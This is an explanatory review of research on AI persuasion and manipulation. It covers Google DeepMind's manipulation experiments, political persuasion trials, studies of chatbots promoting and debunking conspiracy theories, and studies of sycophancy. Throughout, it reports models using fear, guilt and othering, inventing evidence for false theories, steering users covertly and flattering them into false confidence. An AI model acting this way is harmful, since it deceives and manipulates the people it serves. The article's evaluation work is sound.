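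Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups. Participants could not already have a firm opinion of a fund that didn't exist or put their savings into it afterwards, which helps keep the study within the ethical limits on harming participants. In the policy experiments, participants also had to stay in their browser window so that they could not search for the campaign groups and find no record of them. The drawback is that people may give up an opinion about an imaginary supplement more easily than one about a medicine they have taken for years.

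### From a 0 to 100 scale to an odds ratio

The study's main results on belief count people who passed one of two thresholds. Participants who start on the opposite side from the model *flip* if they cross the midpoint of 50. Those who start on the model's side, or at exactly 50, *strengthen* their belief if they move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who starts at 60 has 40 points left and must reach 80. The same rules apply to people who read the cards, with the cards' side in place of the model's.

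These cut-offs can miss large shifts and count small ones. Someone whom the AI moves from 95 to 55 counts as unchanged despite the 40-point drop, but someone who goes from 55 to 45 counts as having flipped. A move from 96 to 98 counts as strengthening. The results therefore show how many more people crossed a cut-off after talking to the AI, and they can't be converted into an average shift in points.

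Participants saw only a petition for the side they had ended up on, and a signature counted only if the model or the cards had argued for that side. A chatbot that persuades people will therefore raise the count of signatures even if it makes no one more willing to sign a petition.

### The results in each subject

The table gives the odds ratios for each AI group compared with the cards. The brackets hold 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If an interval includes 1, the AI may have made no difference.

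| Outcome | Instructions to the model | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Manipulate | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Belief strengthened | Goal only | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Belief flipped | Manipulate | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Belief flipped | Goal only | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
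| Signed petition or sought advice | Manipulate | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Goal only | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Committed bonus money | Manipulate | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Committed bonus money | Goal only | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

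The effects were largest in finance. Among participants who already leaned towards the promoted fund, 17 percent strengthened their preference after reading the cards, compared with 49 percent after talking to the model instructed to manipulate. Among those who had favoured the other fund, 35 percent switched to the promoted one after reading the cards, compared with 65 percent after talking to that model.

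Behaviour changed less than belief. In finance, 52 percent of participants who read cards staked some of their bonus, compared with 60 and 62 percent in the two groups that talked to the AI. In public policy, the AI raised the share who signed a petition for its side from 34 percent to about 40 percent, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, the researchers found no significant effect on either kind of behaviour.

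In health, however, the model given only a goal strengthened the preferences of 50 percent of the participants whose preferences could have been strengthened, while the cards did so for 58 percent. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information it had been given, which made the conversation duller. The participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated this version's knowledge of health 2.78, compared with 4.06 for finance and 4.32 for public policy, and they found it more repetitive.

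The cards themselves are another part of the explanation. The health cards took the form of reviews by users in a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Among people whose beliefs could have been strengthened, the health cards strengthened them in 58 percent, compared with 47 percent for the policy cards and only 17 percent for the finance cards.

Among people who talked to the model with orders to manipulate, the share whose beliefs strengthened was 49 percent in finance, 56 percent in public policy and 59 percent in health. The share was largest in health, where the AI's odds ratio was close to 1, and smallest in finance, where the odds ratio was highest. Some of these people's beliefs would have strengthened anyway, so the raw shares don't measure the AI's effect either, but they show how much the odds ratios depend on the cards.

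In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's announcement of the study, King (2026) describes the AI as least effective on health. For strengthened beliefs, that ranking may be due as much to good health cards as to a weak chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues accept that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern. For flipped beliefs, finance ranks first with either way of counting.

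The same problem affects Google's figures for its newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of that model's tests, gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues measured maximum odds ratios for belief change of 4.76 in finance but 1.42 in health. A single maximum is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the topic and what the control group read.

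### Differences between countries

The countries differed on all four outcomes in all three subjects. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments, for example by donating or seeking advice, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

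Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the places where people will use it. The advice is sensible, but these comparisons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. They combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards, so they show that Indians responded differently to the exercise as a whole, but not whether the AI had a larger or smaller advantage over the cards in India. Some of the gap may also come from the materials, because the policies differed from country to country and India had its own funds.

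### Counting manipulative techniques

To measure propensity, the researchers chose eight techniques from the earlier work of El-Sayed and colleagues, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear, by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones
- "othering and maligning", which means setting an in-group against an out-group and blaming or running down the outsiders
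- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news or the people around them
- making people doubt their own memory or judgement
- making false promises
- applying pressure to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

Another language model then read every reply Gemini gave in the policy experiments and marked any of the eight techniques it found. Propensity, the share of replies that contain at least one technique, was 30.3 percent when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 8.8 percent when it had only a goal. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

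Even at the lower figure, many people could have received a manipulative reply. If the techniques were spread at random, eight replies from the goal-only model would give a person about an even chance of seeing at least one, and eight from the other model would make it almost certain. The techniques probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both chances.

The accuracy of these percentages depends on the AI judge that produced them. Akbulut and colleagues first tested the judge on clear examples that two to five professors had labelled. It gave the right answer 94.8 percent of the time and found 93.8 percent of the replies that did contain a technique. They then tested it on difficult cases, most of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged as manipulative. On these, it matched the labels of human raters only 57.3 percent of the time, and the raters confirmed about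 70 percent of the techniques it reported.

Experts also reviewed a small number of the difficult replies. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the AI judge, and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary people. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI judges manipulation more consistently than lay raters do. They may be right, but 0.15 is still close to chance. Random errors of this kind can't easily explain the gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent, but the exact levels are uncertain.

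The rates also depend on who Gemini is talking to. When a language model played the participant, the judge found manipulative techniques in 64.5 percent of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and 22.3 percent when it was given only a goal. When Gemini had to help the simulated user reach a decision without arguing for a side, the figure was 1.9 percent.

### Do the techniques change more minds?

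In public policy, the model that used manipulative techniques more than three times as often did not change significantly more minds than the model with only a goal. It flipped about 49 percent of its opponents, compared with 46 percent for the other model, and the two did not differ significantly on the other three outcomes either. If the techniques were what changed people's minds, the model that used them more often should have changed more minds.

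This does not prove that the extra techniques had no effect. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the difference in flips between about 3 percentage points in favour of the goal-only model and about 10 in favour of the model with the extra techniques. An advantage close to 10 points would matter a great deal in an election.

In finance, the model instructed to manipulate strengthened significantly more beliefs than the goal-only model, and in health it both strengthened and flipped significantly more. The instruction therefore had a detectable effect on three of the six belief measures but none of the six behaviour measures. Akbulut and colleagues scored propensity only in public policy, where they had validated the judge, so it is unknown whether the model used more of the eight techniques in the finance and health chats or just argued harder. Their conclusion that propensity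 does not consistently predict efficacy is therefore based mainly on one of the three subjects.

For each technique that appeared more than 150 times, the researchers also calculated how strongly its presence in a conversation correlated with the participant's response. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour in the direction the model was pushing. Othering and maligning, and casting doubt on people's surroundings, correlated with more change in belief. The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the correlations could be due to chance.

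The model chose its techniques as each conversation went along, so these results don't show that guilt and fear backfire. It may have turned to guilt after a participant rejected its other arguments. Stubborn participants would then have seen more guilt and changed their minds less, even if the guilt had no effect. Some policies, such as live facial recognition by the police, also lend themselves to fear more than others. And when the judge mislabels replies, any real link between a technique and its effect is harder to detect. Assigning the techniques at random would give a much clearer answer.

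An earlier experiment also found more manipulation without a detectable gain in influence. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it was encouraged to and when its task was only to help the user decide. The company then compared the two models' influence in a study of 610 people in the UK and found no significant difference. A study this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

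### How much of the effect was manipulation?

A participant might support making some Americans work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. If he changes his mind after the chatbot mentions an official estimate that such changes would cause millions of people to lose their insurance, he counts as a flip, just like someone whom the chatbot frightened with an invented danger. Akbulut and colleagues report propensity alongside efficacy, so readers can at least see how much manipulation the model attempted. But the two figures together don't show how many people changed their minds because of the manipulation.

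Fair persuasion may explain a good deal of the finance results. The researchers suggest that people engaged more deeply with the technical details when they could ask questions than when they read cards. If so, part of the largest effect in the study may come from ordinary explanation. A fourth group, whose model argued for the same fund without using any of the eight techniques, could help separate fair persuasion from manipulation. The goal-only group comes closest to this, but its model used the techniques too.

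The experiments also did not test whether anyone ended up worse off. The model promoted the stable fund to some participants and the risky one to others, so it probably moved some of them towards the fund that suited them better. After the task, participants answered questions about their attitude to financial risk. Their answers could help to identify cautious people whom the model had talked into the risky fund, but the chat might have influenced those answers too, so it would be safer to ask the questions before the task.

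Participants' impressions would not have exposed the hidden goal. In the policy experiments, they rated how far they agreed that the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". On average they leaned towards agreeing, although both models argued for one side throughout. The average rating was 3.70 out of 5 for the model with only a goal and 3.50 for the one with instructions to manipulate.

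The stakes were also low. Participants could lose real bonus money, but Akbulut and colleagues accept that the experiments involved no real-world harm and that any controlled online study differs from ordinary life. They tested text conversations between one person and one chatbot, and did not study companionship, romance or mental health, where people may be easier to influence. King also warns that behaviour in the lab may not predict behaviour outside it. The company has published the materials so that others can repeat the experiments. It plans to test audio, video and AI agents next, and is looking for an ethical way to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

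## How far do single conversations with an AI change beliefs and actions?

Unlike Akbulut and colleagues, most researchers who study AI persuasion report how far the average person's views moved, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest such study and was published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions.

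Participants rated how far they agreed with a position, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes. Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, and moved those who initially disagreed by an average of 15.2 points.

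Talking to the AI also had more effect than reading its arguments. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. But a smaller study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reported that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

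### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Later training, which developers use to shape a model's behavior, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in this later training moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points.

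The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older and far larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

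Tailoring arguments to each person added little to AI's persuasiveness in two studies, although many people fear that AI will persuade this way. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This added an average of 0.4 points to the 8.5-point gain without personalisation, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for customised messages.

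The models' strategy made a bigger difference. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's own moral values worked less well than that simple instruction.

The researchers then counted how many checkable factual claims a model made in each conversation, which they call *information density*. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the versions tested. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or how it structures its arguments.

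### Persuasion and accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The training that selected persuasive replies also made the freely available models slightly less accurate.

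The false claims may be a by-product of making so many. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand, a senior author of the study, said that a model which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". The experiments give this some support, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

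Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most effective model, training and instructions. It would shift people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 if they had disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, even though nobody had asked it to mislead.

### Voters in three countries

On the same day, *Nature* published a study by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The team randomly assigned people to an AI that backed one of the two main candidates, according to a study author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. More than 2,300 Americans, about 1,500 Canadians and about 2,100 Poles took part. The American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed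 to be respectful and factual.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations with chatbots moved American participants by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Scientific American reports larger effects in Canada and Poland, and the largest, a double-digit shift, among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. People probably had firmer opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris than about psychedelics. The study also found that those who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade.

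Vargiu and Nai point out that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Comparing this with shifts in candidate ratings is suggestive, but the units differ. A shift of 3 points on the rating scale does not mean that 3 percent of people changed their vote, because someone whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly still vote against them.

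Most of the models' claims were true, but in all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though both had instructions to stay factual.

A common objection to these experiments is that, outside a paid survey, many people would never start a political conversation with an AI, or would leave it after a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this may be the main limit on AI persuasion in practice. Vargiu and Nai add that voters also hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Randomly assigning people to conversations shows how a conversation affects those who have it, but the effect on an election also depends on how many people would choose to have one. Researchers have started to study this in field experiments that last for weeks, and they still disagree about how much influence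 chatbots have in ordinary life.

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Someone who wants to change minds can also hire people to do it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments. These included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

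The AI models moved opinions on British policy questions by about 13 points. The most persuasive human group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, after choosing their own topics and having about eight hours of paid research time. The winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved opinions by 7.2 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations, moved them by 6.9 points, and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7.

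The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still about 4 points larger.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, the difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

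This fits the idea that a chatbot persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly, since the limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation, judging by the reported gain from coaching, and were just as persuasive as the slowed AI. The limits also changed the length and speed of the replies, so the experiment can't show whether the number of claims, length or speed mattered most.

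The setting also favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and everyone was writing to a stranger. A trusted doctor or friend might be more persuasive.

### Twenty-one pence for charity

The last of the four experiments measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, talking with a canvasser, or having a conversation about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

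Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the difference was only 15 pence, and the money was a bonus that people had just received. The experiment shows that a chatbot can influence a real but very small financial decision, but it provides little evidence about whether one could talk people into giving away their savings. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

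Another objection is that participants may report what they think the researchers want to hear. The donations are some evidence against this, because giving up money, even a few pence, is harder to dismiss as politeness than moving a slider, although some people may also donate to look good.

In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had only been polite would not show an effect months later. This is a good reason to think that some of the change was real, but it doesn't show how much, because the other 11 points could have been either persuasion that faded or politeness.

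### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The political experiments mostly concern opinions that reasonable people can hold. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI can also make people believe false claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for or against the theory, and allowed the model to lie. A fact-checking program rated 91 percent of the theories false.

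One participant put the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49 percent. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and supplied invented evidence, and afterwards the participant's estimate was 99 percent. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the estimate fell to 10 percent.

Few people moved this far, but the average shifts were large. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these shifts could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o's safeguards did not stop it from promoting the theories, and it produced similar results, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

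The rise of 13.6 points equals about 1.2 SD. The SD figure is so high partly because everyone had chosen a theory they were unsure about, which kept the SD small.

The experiments had no separate control group, so Costello and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which people who talked to an AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs. Because participants were randomly assigned, the gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups must have come from the conversations. But working out how much each group's conversations contributed to the gap requires assuming that beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same.

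The averages also don't show that large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. Arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 7 percent that far. Yet participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

### Corrections and instructions to be accurate

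After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people almost 6 points more sceptical than when they arrived. The effect of ordinary GPT-4o was just as reversible. These corrections came immediately and dealt with exactly what each person had read, but someone whom a chatbot misleads at home may never receive one.

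Much of the damage was also fairly easy to prevent. In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23 to 6 percent, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against a theory, it remained about as persuasive as before.

Part of this improvement came from the conversations, about 15 percent of the total, in which the model failed to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64 percent of the effect of the version that was free to lie. It could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context, much as the answer about the blood pressure tablets did.

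The fourth experiment used newer models with their usual safeguards, and three of the four still raised belief in the theory: Claude Opus 4.6 by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points, so a developer can build a model that resists such instructions.

Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the increase of about 9 points could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Costello and colleagues add that participants trying to please the researchers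 should have changed their posts along with their beliefs.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, including ones they firmly believe. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how far belief fell on average.

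| Conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2 (GPT-5.2)** | |
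| Standard debunking conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

The effect clearly weakened only when the AI didn't use facts and reasoning. It still told participants in this group that their theory was false, and it used more stories and appeals to empathy, but their belief fell by about a third as much. This is also evidence against the idea that participants simply say what the researchers want to hear. The AI's aim was just as obvious without the facts, so participants who wanted to please the researchers should have gone along with it then too.

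The other results are less conclusive than they look. Each comparison in the first experiment could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Rapport or a neutral manner could still contribute to the effect.

The short replies were at least as persuasive as the longer ones, although they contained about 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26. Hackenburg and Tappin's team measured a gain of 0.3 points per claim on political questions. At that rate, the short replies should have been about 2.5 points less persuasive. The comparison is rough because the topics and ways of counting claims were different, but it suggests that claims which answer a person's own reasons for believing something matter more than the total number.

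### Do warnings help?

Warning people that an AI is biased might protect them, if they discount sources they think are biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists on a question such as whether rent control works or whether trade deficits make a country poorer. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view.

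Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. The strongest version also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a leading politician from that party. This version reduced the AI's effect by 28 percent, with an interval from 16 to 40. Of the people who saw no warning, 34 percent completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest warning. The warned participants wrote more and argued back more.

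In this case the warning reduced the influence of an AI that was correcting people's mistakes. Anyone who wants the public to keep a false belief could use the same method to discredit an accurate chatbot.

A more general warning may work even better against one-sided political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that someone can instruct a language model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the shift in opinion by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60). Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general.

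These results seem to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which telling people about the AI's aim made no clear difference. But that experiment was too small to rule out that telling them halved the AI's effect. Warnings may also have less effect when the AI has strong evidence on its side, as it does against most conspiracy theories. A warning doesn't remove the AI's effect, though. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' election study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still influenced them.

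Without a warning, people often fail to notice that a chatbot is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested a chatbot that steered people towards certain products. Only 22 percent of the people it steered said they had noticed any bias or promotion. People are also poor at spotting false claims. In the experiments against debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener suspected lying.

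### Which of these shifts were harmful?

The clearest harm to the accuracy of people's beliefs occurred in the conspiracy experiments. Most of the theories were false, and the AI made people more confident in them on average. Until the correction, these participants had less accurate beliefs than those randomly assigned to the opposing argument. The experiments show that current models can distort people's beliefs in a single conversation when someone tells them to.

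The political experiments can't show this from the size of the shift alone, because many of the questions depend on values and the models argued for positions on both sides. The fall in accuracy is a better reason for concern, because someone who changes their mind because of an invented statistic has been misled, even if their new opinion is defensible.

In other experiments, the same kind of shift was probably beneficial. ChatGPT brought people's views closer to those of most economists, and the debunking conversations left people with fewer false beliefs. A company that measured only how much its model influenced people would give high scores to both effective debunkers and effective propagandists.

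Nearly all of these models were also instructed to persuade. The results show how persuasive a chatbot can be when a campaign, a company or a fraudster gives it that goal, but not how often chatbots change people's beliefs without such instructions. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a conspiracy theory may be using a system that has no instruction to persuade them and tends to agree with whatever they already suspect.

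## Can an AI distort beliefs without arguing for anything?

A chatbot can distort someone's beliefs even if nobody has given it a side to argue. Many models show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user too readily, so they support whichever side the user takes. A reviewer can't catch this by looking for a hidden goal, because there isn't one, and each reply may look helpful.

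### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta with human judgements. It looked at approval of the user rather than agreement with factual claims. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the answer contradicts the user's words but still validates the user.

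The researchers took 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models approved of what the writer had done in 51 percent of cases on average. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models also endorsed users' actions more often than people did. When users described harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved 47 percent of the time on average.

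That last figure leaves out replies that took no clear side. For the median model, it is based on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about such acts. As a share of all replies, approval was probably closer to one in ten.

Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

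After the live chats, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point higher than the critical group on a seven-point scale of being "in the right", a difference of 25 percent. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower, or 10 percent. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where ratings of being in the right were 43 and 62 percent higher and willingness to repair the relationship was 21 and 28 percent lower. In their messages to the other person, 50 percent of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the critical group.

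Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic AI 6 to 9 percent more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return to it. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that a person had written the reply detectably changed how right they felt. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the explanation.

These experiments compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence, that the critical one lowered it, or both. It's also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. Some of the 800 participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising would have distorted their judgement too.

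### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, use probability theory to show how a sycophantic chatbot can create false confidence in someone who makes no errors of logic. Their example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The model has four steps:

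1. The user sees some evidence and forms a guess, choosing more probable explanations more often.
2. The user tells the chatbot the guess.
3. The chatbot supplies a new example that fits the guess, instead of drawing one at random from everything that is true.
4. The user assumes the example was a random draw and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which favours explanations that made the example more likely.

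Suppose there are only two possible rules. The narrow rule, "even numbers that go up by two", allows 10 sets of numbers. The true rule is the broad one, "any three even numbers", which allows 100 sets, including those 10. After seeing 2-4-6, the user thinks the rules are equally likely and guesses the narrow one. The chatbot offers 8-10-12.

A random draw would produce 8-10-12 one time in 10 under the narrow rule, but only one time in 100 under the broad rule. The example therefore raises the user's odds on the narrow rule from even to 10 to 1, or 91 percent. A second example of the same kind raises them to 100 to 1, or 99 percent, although the narrow rule is wrong and the chatbot has said nothing false. If the chatbot had instead picked at random from the 100 sets that obey the true rule, the first example would have ruled out the narrow rule nine times out of ten.

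The average belief across many users, however, does not change. Take 100 users who start out undecided. Fifty guess the narrow rule and end up 91 percent sure of it. The other fifty guess the broad rule, so the chatbot draws from all 100 sets. On average, five of them get a set that also fits the narrow rule, and they too become 91 percent sure of it. The remaining 45 get a set that rules it out. Average belief in the narrow rule is 55 times 91 percent, divided by 100, which is 50 percent, the same as at the start. A study that measured only the average would find no effect, even though 55 people had become much more confident in a mistake.

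The user wrongly assumes that the examples are a fair sample. Someone who knew that the chatbot had chosen 8-10-12 to fit their guess would learn nothing from it, because the chatbot would have offered it under either rule. But a user given only a general warning doesn't know which replies to discount. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a perfectly rational user could still become dangerously confident in a false belief after a warning that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts did not remove the problem either.

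### Testing the model with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths then gave the puzzle to 557 people. The true rule was "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, typed their guess and rated how likely it was to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the new sets. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot.

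| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random sets of even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Show sets that obey the true rule but break the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Show sets that obey the true rule and fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

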